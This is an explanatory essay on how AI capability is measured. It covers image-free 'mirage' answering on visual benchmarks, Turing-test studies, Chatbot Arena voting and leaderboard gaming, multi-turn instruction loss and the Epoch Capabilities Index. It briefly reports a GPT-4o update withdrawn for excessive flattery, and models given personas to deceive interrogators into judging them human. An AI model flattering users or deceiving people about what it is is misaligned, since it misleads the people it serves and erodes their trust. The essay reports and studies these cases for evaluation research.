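MMMU-Pro is an awkward case because its makers designed it to stop models from answering questions without the image. In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) started from an older test, MMMU, and found that language models with no image input could answer many of its questions. One question asks for the names of the five labelled stages in a drawing of a virus infecting a bacterium. Llama 3 couldn't see the drawing, but it answered correctly by choosing the option that listed the stages in their usual order. Yue and colleagues put the questions to four text-only models ten times each and dropped every question that at least three of the models got right more than half the time. For the 1,730 questions they eventually kept, they raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. They also made a second version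 in which the question appears inside a screenshot or photo. The official score is the average of the scores on the two versions.

GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (47.9%) correctly without images. Asadi and colleagues report that its accuracy with images was 76.0%, so its mirage score is 63% and the images added 28.1 points. They conclude that for every pairing of model and test, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding images.

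Whether this means that text contributed more than images depends on the number of answer options. Asadi and colleagues describe their MMMU-Pro questions as having four options, so random guessing would get about 25%. Subtracting that leaves 22.9 points that GPT-5.1 gained from the text, less than the 28.1 it gained from the images. With the ten-option version, guessing would get only 12.8%, so the text would account for 35.1 points, again more than the images.

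The scores with images may come from a different version of the test. For all three models that can be compared, they are identical to those in Google DeepMind's table for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), which covers a later model, says the company averages scores from the ten-option and screenshot versions. If Asadi and colleagues used the earlier table, and Google had calculated its scores the same way there, they took accuracy without images from an easy version and accuracy with images from a hard one. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), a leaderboard from a model-testing company, lists GPT-5.1 at 83.2% on the four-option version with images. Using that figure, the images added 35.3 points and the mirage score falls to 58%.

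The claim about every pairing also conflicts with counts that Asadi and colleagues report elsewhere in the same study. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images (758 of 2,000 questions) and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and nearly 37 points more with them. Of the three models with published counts, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate with images and the least accurate without them on all three tests. GPT-5.1 fits the claim better. Even after subtracting chance, the text contributed more to its score than the images did, by about 24 points to 22 on MedXpertQA-MM and about 22 to 18 on MicroVQA.

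These corrections make the effect smaller, but it is still large. A model that gets nearly half of a supposedly visual exam right without the pictures is far above chance, and its published score is a poor measure of how well it interprets images. Newer models have since scored so high on the four-option version that it is no longer a useful test. By September 2026 the leader, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 90.6% with images, and Vals AI had stopped running that version on new models.

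### A chest X-ray test without the X-rays

The most striking result in the Mirage study concerns *ReXVQA* (2025), a benchmark of about 696,000 questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. The best model tested, MedGemma, scored 83.8% on 200 randomly chosen cases, and the best of three human readers scored 77.3%. The paper presented this as a milestone at which AI exceeded expert human evaluation.

Asadi and colleagues took a version of Qwen2.5, a language model that cannot take images and, with 3 billion parameters, is small by current standards. They trained it on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions and answers, with the X-rays removed. On test questions held back from training, it beat all the leading image-reading models they compared it with, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. They found its written explanations comparable to the official ones, and sometimes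 indistinguishable from them. Its developers released the original model about nine months before the benchmark came out, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test.

The human readers in *ReXVQA* were radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty. More importantly, the small model had seen 100,000 questions from the same source and could learn which answers tend to go with which wordings. This is the same kind of shortcut as the chest drain that gave away a collapsed lung, except that the clue is in the text. The small model's result shows that outscoring the residents on this test is not evidence of reading X-rays better than they do. This applies to MedGemma's score too, whether or not MedGemma made good use of the images. The small model's result does not show how well AI reads X-rays.

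Carefully written questions can also be answerable without the image. For *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025), 12 biologists wrote questions about microscope images, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. When a language model turned these into multiple-choice questions in the standard way, GPT-4o answered 93% correctly without the images, because the wrong options were vague or implausible to anyone who knew some biology. The team then built a program that answered each question, recorded how it had reached the answer, and rewrote the options so that the same method would no longer work. This cut GPT-4o's accuracy with images from about 80% to 47%. On the final test, random guessing gets 22.0% and human experts got 50.3%. GPT-5.1 gets 43.8% without images, so the rewriting didn't remove the problem for later models.

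### Filtering out the compromised questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy, B-Clean, that works on any existing benchmark:

1. Run every model in the comparison without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any training set, and remove what it gets right too.
4. Run the models with images on the questions that remain.

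The filtering procedure, applied without its optional step to three tests and three models, removed 75.3% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, 74.3% in MedXpertQA-MM and 77.0% in MicroVQA.

| Test | Model | Without images | With images | With images, after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
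| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

Random guessing alone would account for much of what the filter removes. On a test with four options, a random guesser misses three questions in four, so three independent guessers would all miss 0.75³, or 42%, of the questions, and the filter would remove the other 58%. A fourth guesser would raise that to 68%, even though the questions would be no worse. On MicroVQA, three guessers would lead the filter to remove about 53%. The actual removal rates are well above these, so the models did exploit the text, but most of the removals don't prove that a question is faulty.

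The three models' successes without images on MicroVQA overlapped only slightly more than if they had been unrelated. Given the models' separate scores, unrelated successes would have led the filter to remove 79% of the test, and it removed 77%. If a fixed group of questions gave away their answers, the models should have succeeded on the same ones much more often. The pattern fits better with wording that lets a model discard an option or two on most questions and guess among the rest. The models overlapped more on MMMU-Pro, where the filter removed 75% of the test, compared with the 85% it would have removed if their successes had been unrelated.

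Filtering can itself push scores below chance. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA questions (37 of 240), while random guessing on the full test gets 22.0%. The gap is about 2.5 standard errors, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. A model that learned nothing from the images and guessed afresh each time would score at chance. To score below chance, it has to favor wrong answers, and the filter makes this likely because it keeps only questions that the model has already got wrong from the text. If the wording suggests the same wrong option again, the model may choose it again. A model that ignored images completely and always gave the same answer to the same text would score zero after filtering.

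The filter also discards evidence that images help. The published figures imply that GPT-5.1 got 604 of the 802 removed MicroVQA questions right with images. It got 456 right without them, so it answered at least 148 of the other 346 correctly only when it had the image. That is 43%, nearly three times its success rate on the questions the filter kept. Those questions are unusually hard, and a disproportionate number may have a wrong official answer.

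Asadi and colleagues accept that B-Clean scores are relative and should not be compared with scores of models outside the filtered group. They also emphasise that the ranking changed on two of the three tests. On both, Gemini 3 Pro stayed first while the other two models swapped places. After filtering, those two differed by only 1.1 points on one test (428 questions) and 2.0 points on the other (514 questions), which is within the margin of error.

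Oddly, the table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the same MMMU-Pro score before and after the removal of every question it could answer without images. The table mixes versions of the test, which would explain this. Vals AI measured an experimental release of the model at 81.3% with four answer options, and compared with that figure, filtering lowered the score by about 13 points.

Asadi and colleagues also propose a simpler method, which is to report the difference between a model's accuracy with and without images. This keeps all the questions, and a model that doesn't use the images gets a difference of about zero however well it guesses. The method works only if both scores come from the same version of the test.

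### Looking inside the models

Removing an image shows what a model can do without it, but not whether the model uses the image when it is there. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and the larger Qwen3-32B-VL. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. The researchers labelled an answer given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it. They labelled the answer as not mirage-like if the model, when the image was removed, responded that it had no image to go on. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the label from the activations.

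A classifier can predict mirage-like answers by noticing which topics tend to produce them. To prevent that, Ben-Levi and colleagues compared different wordings of the same question about the same picture, some of which led to a mirage-like answer and some of which did not. On VQA-RAD, the probes then predicted whether an answer was mirage-like with 72 to 75% accuracy, compared with about 60% for a classifier that saw only the words of the answer. On MMMU-Pro the advantage was smaller, and for the Qwen model it was only 3 points. Another type of probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached 96 to 97% on VQA-RAD. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had defined the labels by comparing the answers with and without the image.

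Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages arise in two ways. Sometimes the model answers from what the text makes likely. When the text gives too little information for that, the model forms something like a false image and answers from it. As evidence, they measured how much the question alone changed the log-probability that Ovis gave to the correct answer. On average, it rose by 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, whose questions are full of clues, and fell by 0.41 on VQA-RAD. If they are right, rewriting questions would address only the first kind of mirage. They present this division as a hypothesis because their labels are approximate and they did not intervene in the models to test causation.

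### Blurring the part that matters

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, took a more direct route and blurred the part of each picture that the question was about. An automatic detector found the region. Zhang then compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word before and after blurring. With p(w) for the probability of word w with the clear picture and q(w) with the blurred one, the change is

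Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w)),

which is zero if nothing changes. Zhang called a model insensitive to a question if this came to less than 0.05. For a yes-or-no question, confidence in yes could fall from 90% to about 78% before reaching that limit.

Six open models were insensitive on 40 to 97% of questions, depending on the model and the test. The models tended to be insensitive on the same questions, even when their designs had little in common. They did use the pictures in a broad sense. On 200 sampled questions, blurring the relevant region left 42% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers nearly unaffected, while blurring the whole picture left only 6% nearly unaffected.

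To find where the information was lost, Zhang took 83 questions on which blurring the picture made little difference and examined the part of each model that processes images. Using that part's output, a simple classifier correctly identified whether a picture was blurred in 72 to 79% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's preferred answer changed on only 2 to 11% of the questions. Zhang concludes that the vision part detected the blurring but the language part didn't use that information.

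Some of these cases have a more innocent explanation. A blurred dog may still be recognisable, in which case the answer shouldn't change. The detector can also pick the wrong region, and Zhang notes that it works poorly on charts and diagrams, where insensitivity was usually highest. Insensitive answers are also often right. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a particular object is in a picture, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of its least sensitive fifth of questions wrong and none of its most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, a test of basic visual distinctions, it got 15% of the least sensitive fifth wrong and 25% of the most sensitive. Insensitivity to blurring is therefore a reason to check an answer, particularly a confident one, but it doesn't measure how often models ignore the image.

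### Tests that need the picture

Some tests depend on the image much more than others. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, ran eight open models on nine benchmarks, with and without the images. These are the average accuracies on five of them:

| Task | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a marked region (RefCOCO) | 73.5% | 1.6% |
| Counting objects (CountBench) | 78.6% | 9.5% |
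| Reading infographics (InfoVQA) | 66.0% | 16.9% |
| Questions about simple shapes (CLEVR) | 88.8% | 38.2% |
| College exam questions (MMMU) | 46.5% | 42.7% |

These averages would give a mirage score of 92% for MMMU and 12% for counting. The difference is partly due to the answer format, since guessing helps much less when a model has to produce a number or a description than when it picks from four options.

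Fu and colleagues also replaced each image with a short caption written by another model. In about a third of model-test pairs, the model did at least as well with the caption as with the image. On counting and on RefCOCO, captions worked nearly as well as images, even though models failed without either. A test can therefore require information from an image, but little more than a few sentences can hold. The arrangement of several shapes in a scene was harder to describe in a caption.

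Singla and colleagues tried to write questions that could not be answered from the text alone. They collected 540 images from existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new questions about them, including a set written from the image without the original question. Without the images, six small open models got only 1 to 9% of the new questions right. The same models answered 40 to 69% of the original questions correctly with the image but only 5 to 9% without it, so evidently not every visual benchmark can be answered from the text alone.

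When given the images, no model did well on the questions written from the picture alone. The best score was 42.0%, from Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 35.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 31.6%. The questions themselves may be part of the difficulty, because human reviewers had to correct 43% of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied with them. Singla and colleagues report no human score, and they tested only the smaller models without the images.

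In 2024 Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that leading models often failed at basic perception tasks that are trivial for a sighted person, such as counting how many times two lines cross. Models have since improved quickly at some tasks that depend on sight. ScreenSpot-Pro asks a model to find a particular button or icon in a detailed screenshot of professional software, which textbook knowledge doesn't help with. In Google DeepMind's published results, Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.7% and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11.4%, though the two were only 13 points apart on MMMU-Pro. GPT-5.1 trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 5 points on MMMU-Pro but scored 3.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro. That score may partly reflect a lack of training in giving screen positions, but someone choosing a model to operate a computer could not have predicted it from MMMU-Pro's exam questions.

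## How conversational ability is judged

Most remarks in a conversation have no single right reply, so an answer key is little help in judging how well a chatbot converses. Researchers have instead asked people to tell a machine from a person, collected votes on which of two answers is better, and checked whether a model can finish a task when the details arrive over several messages.

### Turing's imitation game

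The mathematician Alan Turing described the oldest of these tests in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), long before any machine could attempt it. He began with a game for three people. A man and a woman, out of sight, answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the usual modern version, the interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine and has to pick the person.

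Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes, so the machine would fool people at least 30% of the time. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the 30% figure was a forecast for around 2000, not a pass mark.

According to The Conversation, 30 judges at a Royal Society contest in June 2014 talked with five chatbots and 25 people, and a program had to fool at least 30% of the judges to pass. Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 10 of them in five-minute chats that it was human. The organisers announced in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. Other experts, including Murray Shanahan, disagreed, according to Imperial College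 London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*.

The sceptics had the better case. The program's claimed age and nationality gave judges a reason to forgive bad grammar and gaps in its knowledge. It fooled 10 of 30 judges, or 33%, but with so few judges the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 50%, and the same program had fooled 29% in a contest two years earlier. More importantly, it failed to convince two judges in three, so it was still fairly easy to tell from a person.

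### A language model chosen over real people

Language models did much better. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) had people chat with one partner and decide whether it was human. With the best prompt, GPT-4 was judged human in 49.7% of games. It was still well behind real humans, although they were judged human in only 66% of games. When there is only one partner, a suspicious judge can call everyone a machine. Making the judge choose between a person and a machine prevents this, and each will be chosen as the human half the time if the two are indistinguishable.

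In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) used this stricter version with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers. In each game, an interrogator had up to five minutes to message a person and a machine side by side. All the language models got a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with recent news and details of the study. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 also got the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

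| Machine | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA is a 1960s chatbot that builds its replies from hand-written rules. Jones and Bergen included it because a 50% result can also come from interrogators who aren't trying. If the interrogators had been guessing, they would have picked ELIZA as the human half the time too, but they picked it in 23% of games.

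The persona mattered more than the choice of model. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 lost most of its games, and GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concluded that the models can appear human but may not be able to work out what it takes to do so.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Interrogators picked it over the real person in 59% of 150 games, which is only just distinguishable from chance. They picked Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

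A Finnish experiment is relevant to Bergen's point about the persona. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game that human players received and had it write its own prompt. They expected it to fail, since models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count. But Segersven and Henttonen counted any result not significantly different from chance as a pass, and with only 36 games the judges would have had to be right about twice as often as wrong for the model to fail. The experiment also didn't include a weak chatbot such as ELIZA to check that the judges could spot a poor imitation. The result is good evidence that a model can write itself a workable persona,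 but weaker evidence that Finns can't tell the model from a human.

### What passing shows

The interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study seldom tested intelligence the way Turing imagined, with chess problems and sums. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited a witness's writing style as the reason for their verdict. Not knowing something was among the most reliable signs that a witness was human. Turing had anticipated this. In one of his sample exchanges, a witness takes half a minute to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets an answer that is off by 100. Turing later suggests that a machine would make such mistakes on purpose.

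Interrogators compared each witness with their own ideas of a person and a machine. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would never be so rude. In the Finnish study, judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right, mostly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. This also explains how GPT-4.5, which was told to play an introverted 19-year-old, could be judged human more often than real people, who had no such instructions. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence.

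People have long disputed whether a machine that passes the Turing test understands what it writes. Turing quoted the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that we can't feel other people's thoughts either, so we judge whether they think by how they behave. He thought few people would dismiss a machine's answers as an easy trick if it could defend its choice of words under questioning, for example by explaining why "a winter's day" would spoil a line of Shakespeare.

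Later critics argued that a process with no understanding could produce good answers. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese but produces convincing Chinese replies by following a rule book. A year later Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to some length and looks up the next line. Block's machine would pass, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent. It would also need far more storage than anyone could build. So passing doesn't guarantee intelligence, but it may still be evidence of intelligence in machines that people can build. Segersven and Henttonen think the critics underrate how much competence fluent conversation takes. They cite a test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

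Using the result does not require first settling what understanding is. The game measures whether a system can pass as a human stranger in a short text chat, which matters for fraud and online trust. It does not measure whether the system's answers are true or useful, and a chatbot that admits to being a machine loses immediately.

### Votes between two answers

People who use a chatbot for help care more about its answers than about whether it can pass for human. Chatbot Arena, a public website that began as an academic project in 2023, collects their opinions. A visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) lists the hidden model names and the variety of prompts among the site's strengths.

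A model's share of votes won would depend on which opponents it happened to meet. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952. It gives each model a positive strength s and sets the chance that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = s_A/(s_A + s_B).

The odds of A winning are then s_A/s_B. The site reports strengths on a logarithmic scale like the one used in chess, with a rating R equal to 400 × log₁₀(s) plus a constant. Substituting this into the formula gives

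P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them, leaving ties aside, since 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) is about 0.64. With a 10-point lead, it should win about 51%.

A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, so it can rank models that were never compared directly. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, A should beat C 76% of the time. This prediction relies on preferences being consistent, which they may not be if voters prefer A for programming and C for poetry. Only differences between ratings matter, since adding 50 points to every model's rating wouldn't change any prediction. A rating of 1,300 therefore shows only how a model's answers fare against those of other models, not how good they are.

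Voters may also prefer an answer because it is longer, better laid out or more flattering. The operators of Chatbot Arena looked into the first two by adding terms for style to the formula:

ln(odds that A wins) = (strength of A − strength of B) + b × (difference in length) + similar terms for headings, lists and bold type.

Here the strengths are logarithms, and b is the advantage of extra length. Length had the largest effect of the features tested, and several models changed rank after the adjustment for style. The adjustment is imperfect, because a longer answer may win by containing more useful information. The clearest evidence on flattery comes from a different set of votes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

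### Who gets to enter, and how often

Developers can raise their ratings on Chatbot Arena by choosing which version of a model to submit for public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million votes on 243 models and found that a few companies could test many unreleased versions on the site without publishing the results. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

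Every rating contains some luck, so the best of several ratings is likely to be too high. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069 points, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. With that margin of error, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high, equivalent to winning 53% of votes instead of 50%. That is a small advantage, but it can change the order of the top models when their scores are close. Real variants differ from one another, so the gain can be larger. It is unclear how much larger, because Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another.

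The operators disputed the critique, replying that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases, and that a developer who tries several models and releases the best one has a better model, not just a luckier score. This is a fair answer where the variants really differ. The effect of luck on the score will also fade if visitors keep voting on the released model. But the reply doesn't address the complaint that only some developers seem to have known they could do this.

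Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed some companies' models far more often than others. In December 2024, after they had asked about this, the operators published a policy committing them to treat models evenly. In the first three months of 2025, individual models from Google and OpenAI still appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while no model from the small company Reka appeared in more than 3.3%. Developers whose models appear more often receive more of the visitors' prompts, which are useful for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this conflict of interest. The experiment still suggests that a high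 rating can partly reflect familiarity with what Arena visitors ask.

The votes measure which answers people like when they write their own prompts, and they do this more directly than any exam. They are a poor guide to accuracy when voters can't check the facts, and they don't show whether either model could keep track of a long task.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often leave details out of their first message and add them later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) measured how much this hurts models' performance by splitting up complete instructions from existing benchmarks. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to calculate how long it takes to reach 60. (Jay gains 12 an hour, so it takes five hours.) In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is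 ready for a snowball fight. Later messages give the rate, the target and the melting. A small language model played the user and revealed at most one piece at a time.

The experiment used 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Laban and Hayashi ran 15 models ten times on each version, for more than 200,000 conversations. On average, the models scored 39% lower when they got an instruction piece by piece than when they got it in full. When they got all the pieces at once as a list, they kept 95% of their full-instruction score, so the rewording doesn't explain the drop. A lack of chances to answer doesn't explain it either, because a conversation counted as a success if the model gave a correct answer at any point.

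The 39% figure is an average of relative losses, not a drop of 39 percentage points. Laban and Hayashi also describe the effect as a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 percentage points, or 28% of the starting score.

To find out whether the models had lost the ability to do the tasks or had become erratic, they compared the ten runs of each instruction:

- Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, roughly the model's best result.
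- Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, roughly the gap between its best and worst results.

Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The models could usually still do the task in a good run, but good runs were less common. But the scoring exaggerates the contrast. Four of the six tasks score answers only as right or wrong, so a model that solves a problem in six runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If it solved that problem every time before the instructions were split, the whole decline counts as lost reliability rather than lost aptitude.

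Judging by the transcripts, models seem to fail because they tend to propose a full solution before they have the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their earlier answer instead of starting again. They also give too little weight to the middle of the conversation. Splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem in the two models that Laban and Hayashi tested this way. Repeating all the details in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59% to 77%, still well below the 93% it scored when given the full instruction at the start. A user whose chat has gone wrong may therefore get better results by starting a new one with all the details in the first message.

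This method tests whether a model can piece together a request spread across several messages and revise its work. The other two methods largely don't test this. But the users were simulated, and they never strayed off topic or withheld a necessary fact, so Laban and Hayashi think real conversations would go worse. Real conversations could also go better, since a real user may notice a wrong answer and object.

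Newer models still do worse when instructions are split. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), all five models tested lost 14 to 22 points. Differences in set-up may explain why these losses are smaller than the earlier ones. GPT-4o, which both studies tested, lost 19 points in the later study and about 31 in the earlier one on the same five kinds of task. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) proposes reducing such losses by rewarding models during training for abstaining as well as for correct answers.

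Real questions show a similar pattern. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used 238 conversations built from patients' own medical questions. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-up questions may be harder than first ones, so the conversation itself may not explain the whole drop. Splitting a fixed instruction across messages avoids that problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) did this with questions that require several facts to answer. Models did worse when the questions were split, whether or not they could look up documents. Llama 3.3 70B was 5.1 points ahead of Google's Gemma when each question came in one message, and about level with it when the question came in parts.

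## Combining many tests into one measure of general capability

Gemini 3 Pro was only slightly ahead of GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro but far ahead on ScreenSpot-Pro, so the size of its lead depends on the test. Comparisons between new and old models have the same problem. A new model may score higher because it is better at most things, or because its developer trained it for that kind of test. Progress is general to the extent that new models do better on tasks that have little in common, including tasks nobody trained them for.

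Averaging a model's scores across tests is a poor way to measure its general capability. Few models have been tested on the same things, because developers stop running a test once scores approach 100%, and old models would score close to zero on many of the new ones. An average also gives a five-point gain on an easy test the same weight as a five-point gain on a very hard one. AI researchers have borrowed statistical methods from exam boards, which face similar problems when two groups of students take different papers.

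### Why scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. Human test scores show the same pattern: people with large vocabularies, for example, tend to be good at puzzles too. Psychologists summarise what these scores have in common as a single number, the general factor, which IQ tests estimate. Language models may also have a general ability that lies behind all their scores, but the correlation between benchmarks does not prove it.

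The correlations don't prove this. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. A model's size could play the part of age. Suppose a model's skill at arithmetic is s + a and its skill at translation is s + b, where s depends on its size, and a and b have nothing to do with size or with each other. If s has a variance of 4 across models, and a and b each have a variance of 1, the correlation between the two skills is

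4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

Among models of the same size, the correlation between the skills is zero. A researcher who saw only the scores would find a strong general factor, even though the skills are related only through model size.

The improvement that larger models show on every test could reasonably be called general ability, but it would not help predict which of two equally large models is the better translator. Scores can also rise together because the tests resemble each other. If most benchmarks involve mathematics and reasoning, a model that improves at those will appear to improve at everything.

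### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI maintains an index that combines scores from dozens of benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, with funding from Google DeepMind. They adapted it from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. The standard version uses right and wrong answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues used only each model's overall score on each benchmark, because the individual answers are often unavailable. Their equation is

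score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Chatbot Arena's ratings use the same formula, but without the slope and with an opposing model in place of the benchmark.

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. On an invented test with a slope of 0.1, a model 20 points above the test's difficulty should score σ(0.1 × 20) = 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88%. A model 20 points below should score 12%, and one 40 points above should score 98%. A more capable model can score only slightly higher, which is how saturation appears in the equation.

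Slopes vary a good deal between real tests. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles made of coloured grids. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
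| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The same ten-point improvement adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so someone who followed only ARC-AGI would think progress was much faster than someone who followed only WeirdML would.

When some models take more than one test, we can compare models that have no test in common. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easy test and model B scores 88%, so B is 20 points above A. B scores only 12% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 20 points above B. Model C took only the hard test and scored 50%, so it is 20 points above B and 40 above A. The equation also predicts the missing scores: C should get 98% on the easy test, and A should get 2% on the hard one. Without B, or another model that took both tests, the scores would not determine the gap between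 A and C.

The slopes and difficulties aren't known in advance, so a program searches for the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. Epoch AI's current version gives each model a range of plausible values. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes are weak evidence of how far a model is from a test's difficulty. The calculation uses no release dates or model sizes, so the steady rise in capability that Ho and colleagues found over time was not built into the method.

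As with Chatbot Arena's ratings, only differences matter, so the test scores alone can't determine the scale's zero. They can't determine its unit either, because doubling every C and D and halving every α leaves every predicted score unchanged. Someone has to choose both, much as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Ho and colleagues had put zero at the difficulty of an older test, WinoGrande, and on that scale GPT-5 scored 2.65. Because the zero is arbitrary, it is meaningless to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though 150 is 15% more than 130. The two anchors have no margin of error, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them.

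### What the points correspond to

Scores on familiar tests help show what a difference in index points means. In Epoch AI's data from 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 1% on the first three tiers of the much harder FrontierMath. GPT-5, which is 20 points higher on the index, scored 87% and 25%. The original GPT-4, at about 126 on the index, had already scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so that test could measure little of the later progress.

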